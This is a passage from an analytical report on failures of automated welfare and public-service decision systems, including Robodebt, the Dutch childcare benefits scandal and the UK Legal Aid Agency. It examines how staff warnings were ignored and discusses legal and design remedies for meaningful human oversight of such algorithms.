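Government officials had objected to averaging before the scheme began. In late 2014 a lawyer at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law and policy, advised that debts based on averaged annual income might not be consistent with the law, which assesses earnings fortnight by fortnight. In January 2015 Andrew Whitecross, an acting group manager there, told Human Services that his department did not support the proposal. According to Macdonald, Whitecross thought it was probably unlawful, would be inaccurate, and would defeat the purpose of fortnightly assessment, which is to pay people when they most need the money.

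Human Services kept the plan but described it differently. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet summary, Human Services officials removed the words "smoothing" and "averaging" from a brief to the minister, along with a statement that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 contained an assurance that the way of assessing income would stay the same, and the committee approved the proposal.

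In early 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, began to examine the scheme. Social Services at first withheld the 2014 legal advice. It then sent the advice with a newer opinion that contradicted it, and said that Human Services had adjusted the process to deal with the earlier concerns. The Royal Commission called this explanation dishonest, because averaging had continued. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law.

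After that, a manager who received a complaint like Taylor's could point to an independent watchdog's approval. That is a fairly good excuse for managers who knew nothing about the hidden advice. The people who misled the Ombudsman therefore also made it harder for more junior staff to be believed.

Further warnings had just as little effect. In March 2017 a tribunal decided that averaging did not provide enough evidence for a debt. The department did not appeal, but it did not apply the reasoning to other cases either. Kristin Lumley, an assistant director at Social Services, had doubted the scheme's legality since early 2017, and her managers turned down a request to consult outside lawyers. In 2018 an acting manager agreed to seek advice, and a law firm delivered a draft that August. Social Services paid for the draft but never had it finalised. Lumley compiled a chronology of all the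 legal opinions and was still asking about the draft in December.

A lawsuit finally forced the government to act. Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in February 2019, and in March government lawyers advised that she had good prospects of winning. Their advice led the department to consult the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, who concluded in September that averaged tax data alone could not prove an overpayment. The responsible minister did not learn of this opinion for five weeks. In November, about five years after the first legal advice, the government stopped raising debts based on averaging alone.

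### What the work did to staff

The Swedish interviews only suggested moral distress, but some Robodebt staff described it plainly. One employee Johnson quotes was used to abuse from the public and could ignore it when confident of doing the job properly, but thought people's anger under Robodebt was justified. "I had to live with myself, so I left," the employee wrote.

Another employee stayed but stopped questioning decisions they knew were wrong. They drank at lunch, often called in sick, and felt so ashamed that they let people abuse them on the phone. "To this day I think I deserved it," they added. This sounds like burnout as well as moral distress, and one may have led to the other. A third told the Royal Commission that they had heard suicide attempts over the phone and were later diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder.

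These reactions also made it harder for the department to notice its mistake. One employee left and another gave up objecting, so managers who had ignored earlier complaints would have heard fewer later. Inside the department, the drop in complaints could have looked like staff getting used to a new system.

The Royal Commission did not assume that all staff had such experiences, and people with strong grievances were more likely to write to it. Even so, it concluded that the scheme had harmed the well-being and morale of some employees. Its recommendations included genuine consultation with frontline staff on new programmes and proper responses to their feedback.

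### Who paid and who was punished

The scheme harmed people on benefits first. It affected at least 430,000 people, according to The Canberra Times, and the government provided 1.7 billion dollars in financial benefits after settling a class action. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being caught up in the scheme, and was confident that these were not the only such deaths.

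Taxpayers also bore a net loss of about 565 million dollars. The government had budgeted for savings of about 4.8 billion, but the scheme saved an estimated 406 million and cost 971 million to run, suspend and wind back.

The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) examined the conduct of 16 people. It found that 12 had broken the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times, according to SBS News' *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*. Campbell committed 12 of these breaches, including failing to ensure the department sought legal advice and creating a culture that stopped people from raising problems. The taskforce also named her successor, Renée Leon, but not the other ten.

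The Australian Public Service Commission wrote that almost everyone it examined had failed to challenge the status quo as concerns emerged. Too few of those who raised concerns and received assurances checked that anyone had acted on them. InDaily reports that some senior officials had overloaded junior staff, then used this to explain why the department had paid too little attention to legal and ethical risks. The taskforce held no single person accountable for the whole scheme, a typical case of the problem of many hands.

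The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it, and published its findings in March 2026. It found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct:

- **Mark Withnell**, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal.
- **Serena Wilson**, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

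The other four, including Campbell and the former minister Scott Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct as the law defines it. An official can break the code of conduct without being corrupt, so this is consistent with the disciplinary findings against Campbell. The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because some of their key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was too weak to prove an offence.

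Both findings of corruption concern people who kept information from other officials, not the calculation itself or the failure to listen to frontline staff. Wilson's case shows that an official who gives a warning and then lets the matter drop can end up with a reason to hide it. In January 2015 she passed on her department's objections to averaging. Two years later, an honest answer to the Ombudsman would have revealed that her department had known of the legal problem all along.

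Taylor received an official honour for her service to public administration, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt hero awarded King's Birthday honour*. Holmes wrote that people like Taylor had restored her faith in the public service and that it was a shame they "were not listened to" (Coade, 2024). Praise after seven years probably does little to persuade other officials that speaking up is worthwhile. Researchers studied what the heads of 113 agencies told staff in the six months after the Royal Commission reported, and ANU Policy Brief's *Making sense of Robodebt's failures is key to cultural reform* concludes that many failed to communicate its lessons.

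### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays parents a benefit towards childcare. Over many years, it wrongly treated thousands of them as fraudsters and demanded large repayments. Three separate faults contributed to this, though people often describe it as an algorithm scandal.

Parents had to pay part of the cost of childcare themselves. The tax office read the law strictly, and the highest administrative court long upheld that reading. A mother who received 10,000 euros but could not prove that she had paid 500 euros of her own share could have to repay all 10,000.

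In a case known internally as CAF 11 Hawaï, a fraud team suspected a childminding agency. The tax office then stopped the benefits of parents who used the agency, without adequate evidence against each of them.

A risk model selected applications for officials to check. One of its factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, so foreign parents faced more scrutiny.

A fairer model would have changed who got checked, but a parent with a missing receipt could still have lost a whole year's benefit. Even under a milder law, managers could still have treated a group of parents as suspects.

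The best-known internal warning came in March 2017, when Sandra Palmen, a senior legal specialist in the benefits department, advised the tax office to compensate the parents in the Hawaï case. According to a debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the tax office did not follow her advice.

The accounting firm PwC later reconstructed what had happened to the memo. According to a summary of its findings in answers to the Tweede Kamer, managers discussed the case at an away day that same month. They then set up a working group on compensation, spoke to a lawyer for some of the parents, and updated the finance ministry. These steps may have made it seem that somebody was dealing with the warning, but the responsible state secretary later told the Tweede Kamer that there had been no adequate follow-up in 2017.

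The tax office then left the memo out of its reply to a freedom-of-information request, according to PwC. The Tweede Kamer's *Aandachtspunten bij het PwC-rapport memo-Palmen* (2022), a paper by members of parliament who examined PwC's findings, lists other omissions. An official advisory committee under Piet Hein Donner did not have the memo for either of its reports, in 2019 and 2020. Officials also left it out of a timeline for parliament and out of the documents they gave to the parliamentary inquiry into the scandal. The memo emerged only during that inquiry.

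The memo's absence affected who got the blame. Donner's committee wrote about the harshness of the benefits system but not about reprehensible conduct, and the members of parliament believed the memo would have made a difference. With it, investigators would have known that a specialist inside the tax office had recommended compensation in 2017 and that her managers had not provided it. Not knowing this made it easier to conclude that officials had just been applying a severe law.

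The inquiry published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020. It criticised the tax office, ministers, the parliament that had passed the law and the administrative courts that had upheld the harsh reading of it. The government resigned the following month, but this did not establish who had decided not to use Palmen's advice. Members of the Tweede Kamer were still asking afterwards whether the tax office's former director-general had given PwC and the inquiry different accounts.

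### Payment errors at the Legal Aid Agency

The Legal Aid Agency pays lawyers to represent people who cannot afford one. In April 2016 it introduced a new computer system that partly automated the assessment and payment of barristers' claims. Connected by Data's *What happens when workers are ignored during digital transformation?* reports that the system had an error rate of 19% at one point, compared with 3% for caseworkers.

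The figures do not establish that automation made errors six times as common. Connected by Data, a group that campaigns for public involvement in decisions about data, does not give the source of either figure, the date of the 19% or the number of claims behind it. The system's figure may come from its worst period and the caseworkers' from an ordinary one. The system and the caseworkers may also have handled different kinds of claim. The figures are, however, consistent with the other problems the case study describes, including overpayments, audits and corrections.

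The agency had not consulted caseworkers about the system or what it should do, and the channels for giving feedback once it was running were weak. Caseworkers complained about the lack of training, the extra work and unrealistic productivity targets. A union representative who worked there said of managers who introduce such systems, "they don't fully understand it and yet they won't consult".

Some of the errors favoured the people making the claims, because the system accepted certain barristers' submissions without checking them. Overpayments like these can go undetected for longer than false debts, since a barrister who is overpaid may not notice, while someone who receives a false debt has good reason to complain. This makes caseworkers and auditors more important.

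The case study is mainly evidence that the agency made it difficult for caseworkers to report the error rate. It does not describe a caseworker making such a report and a manager dismissing it. Caseworkers had to cope with the extra work, barristers spent unpaid time struggling with the software, and public money went on overpayments. Morale fell, and in 2021 the agency acknowledged that difficulty keeping staff had become a risk to the whole organisation.

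### Where the warnings stopped

| | Australia | Netherlands | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who saw the problem | Frontline staff, policy officials and lawyers | A senior legal specialist | Caseworkers |
| Where the warning stopped | Among senior officials, some of whom hid it from Cabinet and the Ombudsman | Among benefits managers, and later on its way to investigators | Often before it started, because the agency did not ask staff |
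| Main obstacle | Managerial | Managerial, with a harsh law as cover | Probably managerial, with technical faults as well |

The Australian department could change its system quickly when it had a strong enough reason, so the obstacle was clearly not technical. Johnson quotes a former employee who saw the department cancel a 10,000-dollar debt within an hour because a woman on the phone said she would take her own life. When the press attacked the scheme in early 2017, the department also added a manual step before any averaging.

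The law was also clear to the officials responsible for it, at least in 2014. The obstacle was a promise of billions in savings that depended on averaging. Anyone who accepted Taylor's argument would have had to tell a minister that the money did not exist. Each year there were more debts to repay, and more officials who would have to explain why they had said nothing.

The Dutch case is less clear-cut because the law itself was harsh. An official who reclaimed a whole year's benefit could sincerely believe they had no choice, and the courts agreed for a long time. But Palmen's advice was about compensating particular parents for what the tax office had done to them, and managers could have acted on it without waiting for parliament to change the law.

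Britain's system had major technical outages in 2019 and 2020 that better management might not have prevented. But by consulting caseworkers, managers could still have learned earlier that the system was approving claims it should have flagged.

### Cases where a warning may have worked

These cases are well known because things went badly wrong, so they cannot show how often agencies ignore their staff. Suppose officials report 100 faults, and agencies quietly correct 95 of them. If the other five become scandals, someone who studies only scandals will find that agencies ignored every warning.

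Looking at abandoned systems reduces this problem only a little. In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) identified 61 occasions when public bodies in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States cancelled or paused an automated system. Agencies do sometimes stop, but cancellations are visible, and the count misses any system that a developer repaired soon after a caseworker complained.

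One large correction took place in New South Wales, where the revenue agency can take unpaid fines directly from people's bank accounts. *How to Demonstrate Trustworthy Use of AI in Public Services* (Smith, Gillespie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agency automated this process, and its seizure orders rose from 6,905 in 2010 to 1.6 million in 2018. Only about 2% of the orders succeeded, and the software did not check whether losing the money would leave someone in serious trouble.

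The agency began to protect a minimum balance in people's accounts in 2016. In 2018 it added a model that uses more than 20 facts, such as age, address and the amount owed, to identify people who may be vulnerable. A caseworker contacts the people it flags and can agree on an alternative to payment, such as a drug rehabilitation programme. In 2019 the agency introduced human oversight of the seizures. Officials thus regained some of the discretion that automation had removed.

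However, Smith and colleagues attribute the change to a surge of public complaints, bad press and an inquiry by the state's ombudsman. The complaints added to staff's work, and staff may have objected too, but there is no evidence that their objections caused the correction. The researchers chose this case because the new system was well received, so it has the opposite selection problem to Robodebt.

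The case closest to a successful staff warning comes from the Swedish employment service, where staff noticed that letters were missing, which led to the discovery that people had been wrongly denied benefits. Because staff had started from the missing letters rather than from a decision they thought absurd, managers could treat the problem as a technical fault without having to admit that the policy behind the system was a mistake.

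## Rules and designs that let officials correct the system

Colleen Taylor and Sandra Palmen knew what was wrong but could not get anyone to correct it. Legislators have tried to give officials like them more power by requiring human oversight of automated decisions. Researchers and regulators have also proposed changes to software and office procedures. Few of these remedies have been studied as thoroughly as the problems they address.

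### European law on automated decisions

The main European Union rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions, for example when a law authorises the decision and protects the person's interests.

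European data protection authorities require human involvement to be meaningful, so an organisation cannot avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions just by having an official approve every output. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that gives banks scores estimating how likely people are to repay a loan. The bank made the final decision. But according to a document from the Dutch senate, the Eerste Kamer (2025), the court ruled that Article 22 applies if the decision depends mainly on the automated score, even when a human formally takes it.

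Under this reasoning, the official's signature on the engineer's letter would matter little. The decision to refuse the engineer in 2020 depended on the tool's result, so a court might well treat it as automated if it accepted that losing a place in a coaching programme affected her significantly. The agency would then need a legal basis for automating the decision, with safeguards for the engineer.

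However, Article 22 gives rights to the jobseeker, not the official. An agency could comply by letting officials overrule the tool, but it could also ask the legislature to permit fully automated decisions.

Later that month, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court ruled on the model that sorts Austrian jobseekers by their chances of finding work. It set aside a lower court's judgment that had favoured the employment service, which had argued that its advisers made the final decisions. According to the Dutch data protection authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the ruling requires an agency to train and instruct its staff not to adopt the algorithm's results uncritically. This requirement helps officials more than a bare right to disagree, but training alone would not have let the engineer's official change a "no".

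The EU's AI Act treats AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, a category that may include some jobseeker tools. Under Article 14, developers must design a high-risk system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the agency using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

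These two articles describe almost exactly what the engineer's official lacked, but they do not apply yet. An amendment adopted in May 2026 postponed the rules for this group of systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). The rules were delayed partly because the European standards bodies had twice missed deadlines for the technical standards that developers are meant to follow. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment mostly provided more time.

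Article 22 may change too. The European Commission has proposed turning the article's ban with exceptions into a permission with conditions, according to *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. An early draft by the member states appeared to drop this change, which EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed. The member states agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents it as a simplification. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), so the existing Article 22 remains in force for now.

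### What makes an intervention meaningful

*TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, lists four conditions for effective oversight, drawn from earlier research. Officials must have a way to intervene, have the information they need to evaluate the system's output, be free to override it, and intend to protect the people affected. The official in the engineer's case had the right intentions and one crucial piece of information, but he could not change the result himself.

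Formal **authority** to reject a result is not enough if officials are discouraged from using it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three categories, and advisers could formally change the category. But their handbook warned that the system recorded every change. One adviser recalled that a trainer who had helped design the tool told staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it". Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, concludes that officials need to know they can reject a result without punishment, but that agencies should still check the quality of officials' decisions.

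How much **time** an official needs depends on the decision, and the Dutch authority sets no minimum. Ten extra minutes for each of 100,000 decisions a year adds up to almost 17,000 hours, or the work of about ten full-time officials. An agency that bought the software to save staff time may be reluctant to use that time to check the results.

**Competence** includes knowing the work well enough to decide without the algorithm. Officials should also know roughly how the algorithm reaches its results, how often it is wrong and which groups it flags more often. If nobody can master both the casework and the technology, the Dutch authority suggests that caseworkers and technical specialists review results together.

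Officials can sometimes intervene meaningfully without understanding an algorithm's data and processes, although some respondents to the authority's consultation on its guidance said this was impossible, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making*. The official handling the engineer's case did not have to understand a neural network to see that a clause in her contract explained her 600 days on the register. But he could not have discovered from one meeting that the tool was retrieving the wrong region of birth, or that its estimates were too low for everyone in her town.

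The Dutch authority published its final guidance in July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). The consultation version is mainly a set of questions for agencies to ask themselves, with examples such as a misplaced comma that makes an ordinary payment look like fraud. The examples show what a person might notice, but not how often people notice such things.

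Officials' good intentions are the hardest condition to arrange. The EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's research service in which 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions, some with recommendations from either an AI system built to reduce bias or one that was not. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their employer's interests before fairness. An official with plenty of time and authority might still approve a result that unfairly saves the agency money.

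### Green's objection to human oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by algorithms, some emphasised that officials keep their discretion, and the strictest demanded meaningful human input. Green argues that all of these policies rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee an algorithm effectively, although most research suggests that people cannot do so reliably.

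The second part of the argument is that when policymakers make that assumption anyway, a requirement for oversight makes a faulty system seem safe to adopt, because an official will supposedly catch its mistakes. If the official misses one, the agency and the software company can blame the official, so an oversight law can create a moral crumple zone.

In advice from October 2024, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) accepted that Dutch agencies may automatically select people for closer examination without a specific law, if they have first investigated and dealt with the risk of discrimination and a person then meaningfully assesses each case. Because this permission depends partly on the official's check, agencies have a strong reason to describe such checks as meaningful, whether or not they are.

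Green's alternative is **institutional oversight**, which has two stages:

1. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency explains in writing why it suits the task. It also provides evidence that the algorithm improves officials' decisions and that any planned human oversight works.
2. The agency publishes this justification and may not use the algorithm until the public has had a chance to review it and a democratic process has approved it.

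If an algorithm is untrustworthy or violates fundamental rights, the agency should not use it, even with a person checking every result.

This would have required the Swedish agency in 2020 to publish a comparison of its officials with the network and to test whether officials did better with the network's help, neither of which it had done. The agency would also have had to defend in public the rule that stopped officials from correcting a "no". The official might then never have had to deliver the engineer's refusal.

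Requiring review and approval before launch delays a new system, which also harms people if the system would have been better than the officials it replaced. Approval doesn't guarantee quality. Ministers approved Robodebt after officials misled them, and the Dutch parliament itself passed the harsh law on childcare benefits. A review before launch also misses faults that appear later, such as the Swedish data error of 2020.

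#### Officials do catch some errors

The best reply to Green comes from Allegheny County, where staff noticed many children who were in danger even though a technical fault had made their scores too low. So people can sometimes oversee an algorithm well enough to prevent serious harm. Removing staff from these decisions because they miss some errors would have left those children worse off.

Green does not propose removing them, however. The Allegheny staff also had unusual advantages, including access to the correct records. Their success qualifies the first part of Green's argument but does not answer the second. Staff who quietly compensate for a fault may even prolong it, because the agency sees fewer bad outcomes.

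The EDPS takes a position between the two. It regards human oversight as one safeguard among several, and not as an excuse for using a defective system. Where officials rely heavily on recommendations, it wants agencies to treat the system as if it decided alone. It describes an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed the tool's recommendation in 95% of cases. The tool may usually have been right, or officers may seldom have questioned it, and an agency would need to examine the cases to know which.

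### Overrides that need a reason but no permission

An agency can let officials override a result on their own authority, provided they record why. The Swedish agency's current instructions come close to this. Of all the remedies, this one would have most directly helped the official handling the engineer's case. He could have recorded that her contract had barred her from working for competitors until the previous week, then given her a place the same day.

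Having to ask permission does seem to discourage overrides, as it did in Sweden and perhaps in Allegheny County. Without that barrier, officials may override more good results as well as more bad ones. In the German comparison of caseworkers with a model, the caseworker was right in only about 175 of every 400 disagreements. The effect on accuracy depends on which disagreements the caseworkers act on:

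| Rule | Correct predictions per 1,000 jobseekers |
|---|---|
| Always follow the model | 645 |
| Always follow the caseworker | 595 |
| Follow the caseworker in 100 disagreements, of which the caseworker is right in 70 | 685 |

The last row is invented, but it shows what an agency should aim for. Officials need to override the model when they have important information that it lacks, and only then. Asking them for a reason may encourage this, because "starts a job on 1 March" is easier to write down and check than "seems capable". The reasons Swedish officials gave in 2022 are consistent with this, since the officials did best when they knew that someone had a job or was about to start one.

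An agency could go further and accept only factual reasons for an override. This would make overrides more consistent but exclude some of what officials do well. The Dutch authority points out that an experienced interviewer may be unable to explain a doubt about an applicant with the precision of an algorithm's score. The doubt might be sound or prejudiced, and a reader cannot always tell which from the written reason.

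Giving officials wider discretion brings back some of the problems automation was meant to solve. Swedish officials with broadly similar jobseekers made very different decisions, and their overrides gave more of the extra places to men. Two engineers with the same contract could again get different answers because one official asked about the contract and the other did not.

To limit this, an agency can compare officials' decisions and tell them how accurate their overrides are. But the Dutch authority warns that monitoring can make officials less willing to question an algorithm. The record of changes had this effect in Poland. An agency might reduce officials' fear of questioning the system by separating the reviewers who look for its faults from the managers who assess staff. It could also monitor how often officials accept wrong results, so that agreeing with the system is no longer the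 safe choice.

An official who must write a paragraph to disagree with the system, but only click to agree, has a reason to agree when tired. The Dutch authority wants officials to be able to justify accepting a result as well as rejecting it. Requiring written reasons for both would remove the imbalance but add paperwork to every case. An agency could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of cases where the official agreed.

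### Showing how uncertain a result is

If the system had shown the engineer's chance of finding a job as a percentage, along with the limit, her official would have seen that she had missed a place by three percentage points. He would still have needed permission to help her, but he would have had a much stronger argument.

The percentage does not show how reliable the estimate is. If the model's estimates for people with similar records are often wrong by ten percentage points, 44% and 47% are practically the same. The EDPS recommends showing the reasons for an output along with a confidence score, which indicates how far officials can rely on that output.

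The evidence that this changes decisions is mixed. In one experiment the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from AI, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong. One remedy the EDPS draws from this is to show how confident the AI is, but the experiment did not test that remedy. In Douglas County, the screen showed what each risk score meant as a percentage, but the teams discussed only the score.

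Explanations can also make decisions worse. In another experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. When they received a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation, they chose the right treatment significantly less often. Other research cited by the EDPS found that simple explanations reduced overreliance when the task was difficult. An agency would therefore have to test its screen with its own officials.

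Information about uncertainty is probably more useful if it changes how a case is handled. The EDPS suggests that a system should pass unclear cases to a person, for example when someone's declared income conflicts with the records. In the engineer's case, a result within five percentage points of the limit could have led to a longer interview before anyone decided. This rule would require more interviews, and it would not help someone whose estimate was wrong but outside that range. A jobseeker might also find a very low percentage discouraging, although an agency could show it only to the official.

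#### Hiding the result at first

Another option is to let officials form their own view before they see the system's output, so that the output doesn't become the starting point for their reasoning. The Dutch authority calls this cognitive forcing and suggests it as a test of whether officials really have room for their own judgement.

In Douglas County, teams decided before seeing the prediction and then rarely changed their minds. An agency that always hides a good prediction until officials have decided may therefore lose most of the prediction's value. Hiding it in a random selection of cases would preserve more of that value and still show how much the output usually sways officials. It would also give them regular practice in deciding alone.

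### A channel to developers, with a duty to answer

An override helps only one person, so officials also need a way to report a fault to someone who can correct the software. An official might notice, for example, that the system flags people with a certain level of education unusually often. The Dutch authority says an agency should be able to adapt the process and the algorithm in response to officials' feedback, and asks whether the people who evaluate it have the right skills.

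Allegheny County had a channel for comments, but some staff got no reply and gave up. A duty to answer would address this by requiring the developers to tell the official, within a fixed period, either what fault they had found and what they would do about it, or why they thought the result was right. Explaining why a result seemed right could also correct a misunderstanding, such as the Douglas County workers' belief that the tool used criminal records.

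The engineer's official might be told that the tool has no information about contracts and that adding a field would cost too much for the few people it would help. That answer would not change the engineer's result, but officials would know that they must ask about contracts at the first meeting and override the tool where necessary.

If 200 officials each reported five cases a year and an analyst needed two hours to investigate each one, the agency would spend 2,000 hours a year on investigations, more than a full-time job. Grouping similar reports would reduce this time and show which problems recur. Officials would still report very few of the errors that look sensible.

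None of the agencies described here had a duty to answer, so there is little evidence about how well one works. Robodebt suggests that such a duty has limits, because senior officials did answer Taylor, but only with an assurance. A reply is more useful if someone outside the project can read it alongside the report, because that makes it harder for a manager who depends on the project's savings to close the matter with an assurance.

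### Checking for repeated faults

Since officials overlook plausible errors, an agency also has to search for them. One method is to draw a random sample of results and have experienced officials decide those cases afresh. The size of the sample matters a great deal for rare faults:

| Results reviewed | Chance of including at least one case of a fault that affects 1 in 100 people | Same chance for a fault that affects 1 in 1,000 |
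|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

Even then, the reviewers have to recognise the fault. The engineer's contract would not be in her file, so someone would have to ring her.

The EDPS adds that checking a sample usually reveals an error only after the decision has taken effect, and doesn't protect people outside the sample. It recommends reviewing more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and making sure the sample covers different groups. Officials' reports can also help the agency find errors. After one report about a wrongly recorded region of birth, the agency could look up everyone with the same feature, which is much less work than finding them through random sampling.

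The Dutch authority proposes testing the officials as well, by planting false data or a wrong output and seeing whether anyone objects. It compares this to mystery shopping. Airport security similarly inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments and tells the operators at once whether they spotted them. The EDPS thinks this keeps people alert when real errors are rare. In casework, the agency would have to keep planted cases from affecting real people, and officials who feel their employer is trying to trick them may become more cautious about overriding anything.

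A second official can also check the first. This **four-eyes principle** works best if both assess the case independently, because a reviewer who has read a colleague's decision tends to use it as a starting point. A second assessment roughly doubles the work, so it is practical only for serious decisions. It would not help if both officials lacked the same fact, or if neither could change the result.

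### Caseworkers in the design process

Much of this effort is necessary because designers did not know how caseworkers do their job. The Dutch authority therefore recommends involving officials in designing the algorithm and the procedure around it, then testing both with them before launch. A test should show how much time officials need, what knowledge they lack, and which facts they think the algorithm is missing. If the Swedish agency had asked officials to try the tool on cases like the engineer's, they might well have objected to being unable to correct a "no".

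For *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making* (2021), Ammitzbøll Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller held a workshop on AI with 35 Danish caseworkers from different public services, then interviewed five job placement specialists. The caseworkers saw the most value in AI that could help them make a case to other people, such as when they asked managers for extra resources or explained to an unemployed person why a programme was suitable. They also depended on one another's notes, so they did not experience a decision as something one official makes alone.

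A tool like this might have helped the official in the engineer's case by finding earlier jobseekers who had been kept out of work by a contract and were hired soon after it ended. He could have taken those cases to the working group. But such a tool could also supply evidence for whatever an official already believed. It could have strengthened the Douglas County teams' habit of questioning only the scores they disagreed with.

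The Danish study shows what caseworkers want, but it did not build a system and test whether decisions improved. Workshops also take caseworkers away from their clients, and those who attend may be more interested in technology than their colleagues. If the attendees share a prejudice, the designers may build it into software used by the whole country. The old Dutch grants officers, for example, might have asked for a field recording whether a student could sew. Jobseekers could object to such a field, which is a good reason to invite them too.

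Participation can also become a formality. The Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a Dutch government notice, presents the data protection authority's guidance as a way to make decisions thoughtfully and prevent unintended exclusion. But such guidance does not oblige an agency to change anything its caseworkers criticise. A stronger rule would make the agency publish the caseworkers' objections and its replies before launching the system. This would fit well with Green's written justification.

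### An ombudsman for automated welfare

AUTO-WELF's policy brief proposes an ombudsman, who could help when an agency's own managers are the obstacle, as they were in Australia and the Netherlands. The engineer's official could report her case to the ombudsman after the working group had refused an exception. One complaint might achieve little, but an ombudsman who received similar reports from many offices could see that the tool was repeating a mistake.

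Existing ombudsmen have had some success. One helped bring about the safeguards on automated fines in New South Wales, and another's criticism preceded Finland's law on automated decisions. But they intervened in general problems, and an ombudsman can take months to reach a finding. An official who can override the result would usually be more help to a jobseeker who needs a place now.

A specialised office would cost money and might duplicate the work of data protection authorities and general ombudsmen. To avoid being misled, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman was over Robodebt, it would need the power to demand internal documents and to question caseworkers without their managers present. Caseworkers would need protection from dismissal for answering.
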